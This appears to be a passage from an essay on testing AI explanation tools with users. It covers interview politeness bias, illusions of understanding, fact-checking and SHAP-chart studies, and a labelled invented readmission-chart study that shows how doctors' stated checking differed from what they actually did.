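More recent work suggests that some tools may do little to help even a diligent user. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI agents tried to predict a language model's behaviour, with or without tools for reading its internal activity. None of the three AI systems tested as agents did better with the tools than with the transcript alone, and one did worse with two of the tools. The result may not carry over to people, who might use the same tools differently.

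### How interviews flatter a tool

People tend to praise what they think the interviewer made. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, interviewed 450 auto-rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore, all men. In one experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones but said that one phone used her new video player. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the phone linked to her. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. Rickshaw drivers preferred the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made its picture obviously worse.

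Doctors may feel less pressure to please a researcher than the drivers did. Whether the interviewer was foreign or local made no significant difference among the students, which suggests that social distance matters. But a junior doctor may find it hard to criticise a chart in front of the consultant who designed it. Dell and colleagues cite public-health research that recommends asking about events and behaviour instead of opinions. For example, politeness is less likely to affect a doctor's answer to "When did you last open the chart?" than to "Do you like it?"

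People also overrate their own understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how things like zippers and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion among non-technical users of SHAP explanations, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants' sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. An interviewer who asks "Is that clear?" without following up will hear only the inflated judgement.

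In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people best understood the stated content of the explanations they rated as easy, so such ratings have some value. The ratings are much less informative about whether people also draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support.

Finally, an explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much after seeing misleading explanations as after seeing truthful ones that revealed the bias. Better interview questions would probably not have exposed the deception, because participants were responding sensibly to what they saw and lacked the information that would have revealed the problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates plausibility (whether an explanation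 makes sense to people) from utility (whether it helps them) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output). Users can judge plausibility, but faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself.

### Helpful explanations that left reliance unchanged

Sun's thesis includes a user study that combines thinking aloud, interviews, ratings and records of behaviour. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that judges whether claims are true, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that people could click to open.

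The team first watched five people think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. When participants fell silent, the team prompted them with questions such as "What was your first impression when you saw this screen?" The first three participants often focused on the evidence and ignored the AI, because they could decide whether a claim was true without it. The researchers then changed the question from "true or false" to "use the AI's prediction or do more research" and limited participants to five minutes per claim. The last two participants paid more attention to the AI.

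Without these sessions, the experiment might have measured how well people read documents. But people had mostly ignored the AI when the task was to check a claim, and the new task directs their attention to it, much as a proxy task does. The results may therefore overstate how much explanations matter in ordinary fact-checking.

In the main experiment, 208 online participants judged eight claims each. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated. The first two groups rated their explanations as more helpful than the third group rated the restatement, at 3.88 and 3.80 out of 5 compared with 3.32, and said they used them more. Yet the explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. Across all groups, participants followed 73% of its correct predictions and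 36% of its incorrect ones.

The click records showed an effect that did not appear in the ratings or decisions. Of the people without real explanations, 83% opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking. This did no measurable harm in this study, but the researchers had tidied the explanations by hand, and skipping the evidence might be riskier with less careful summaries.

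People who said they trusted the AI more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. (The paper also gives negative correlations within all three groups. Since the groups had similar average trust and reliance, these figures can't all be right. The negative ones probably describe trust and the use of evidence, which they fit well.)

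The written answers showed that, with the names of the sources removed by the researchers, some participants treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. The study's rating scales did not measure this. This tendency suggests that a false claim with a precise number could be especially persuasive.

### Reading too much into a chart

The nine lay people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed also made assumptions to fill gaps in explanations other than the SHAP chart. Some explanations were curves showing how one applicant's predicted score would change as a single feature varied. One participant concluded that the feature with the steepest curve had "affected the current result the most", which the curve can't show. Another drew a similar conclusion, then took the SHAP chart's apparent agreement with it as proof that the method worked.

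The follow-up experiment quantified this finding. Each of the 316 participants answered ten questions about an explanation, and the right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". Without help, people recognised only 29% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP charts and 16% of those about curves. People who had practised with the full chatbot recognised 66% and 61%. They had spent longer on the study and had repeatedly heard what an explanation couldn't show, so they may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. But they also did better on the answerable questions, so they weren't choosing it indiscriminately.

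Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand didn't change significantly, despite the large gain in actual understanding. A simpler chatbot that stated an explanation's limits but didn't offer another explanation raised recognition for SHAP from 29% to 50%, but people who used it rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people without help did. A designer who relied on that rating might have rejected a version that improved understanding.

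### What scores miss

Interviews are still the best way to find causes. In the 2024 experiment, only the participants' comments showed that static and interactive tools needed different remedies. Interviews have also uncovered unplanned uses, such as entering a lower age for an unusually fit patient. They have also identified information that a model lacked, such as what the Danish clinic's applicants had written in their own words.

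Behaviour can be ambiguous too. A doctor who opens the chart may not read it, and one who rejects a prediction may have spotted an error or may reject every prediction. Interviews can also show that a task measures the wrong thing, as they did for the fact-checking study. So it makes sense to use what people say to find possible explanations for their behaviour, and then test them.

### Joining talk and behaviour

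Thinking aloud may change how people use an explanation, so doctors could work through the first cases silently and think aloud only during later ones. The silent cases should include some deliberately incorrect predictions. The researcher should report how often doctors follow correct and incorrect predictions separately, because a single reliance rate would combine the two.

The doctors could also be asked to predict the model's output for new patients, with some questions where the right answer is "cannot tell". As the experiment with the meals showed, this doesn't test whether the explanation will help them make decisions. The software can record whether a doctor opens the chart, checks the patient's notes or changes her decision, which is more reliable than asking her later.

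The interviewer should be someone who didn't build the tool, using a script that doesn't say who did. To estimate how much of the praise is politeness, a researcher could also show some doctors two identical charts and call one the new version. This is a small deception, so it would need ethical approval, and the doctors would need to be told afterwards.

### When themes and decisions disagree

In an invented study of the readmission chart, 12 doctors each decide silently which of 12 patients need a nurse's visit. They see only the model's score for six patients, and both the score and the SHAP chart for the other six. For half the doctors, the researcher swaps which set of six comes with the chart. In each set, the model is wrong about two patients because it has counted the current stay as an earlier admission.

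| | Score only | Score and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 40 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 10 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Correct decisions | 54 of 72 | 50 of 72 |

The doctors accepted more wrong predictions with the chart than without it, but in the interviews afterwards, ten of them said that the chart let them check the model. A researcher with only the transcripts would probably make that claim a theme and recommend the chart.

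The researcher then listens as each doctor thinks aloud about two more cases with the same fault. The doctors accept 15 of the 24 predictions. For 11 of those 15, the doctor reads the admissions bar, says something like "yes, that fits", and moves on without opening the patient's record.

So the doctors did check, as they had said, but they checked whether the reason sounded plausible, not whether it was true of the patient. The researcher rewrites the theme to reflect this. She also suggests printing the dates of the admissions beside the bar so that a doctor can see that one of them is today's.

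Six extra mistakes among 12 doctors could be due to chance, so she shouldn't report that the chart causes over-reliance. She also can't report that it helps doctors catch errors, no matter how many of them said it does. Her next step is to test the version with dates on new doctors and to include some errors of a different kind, since printing the dates would only expose this kind.
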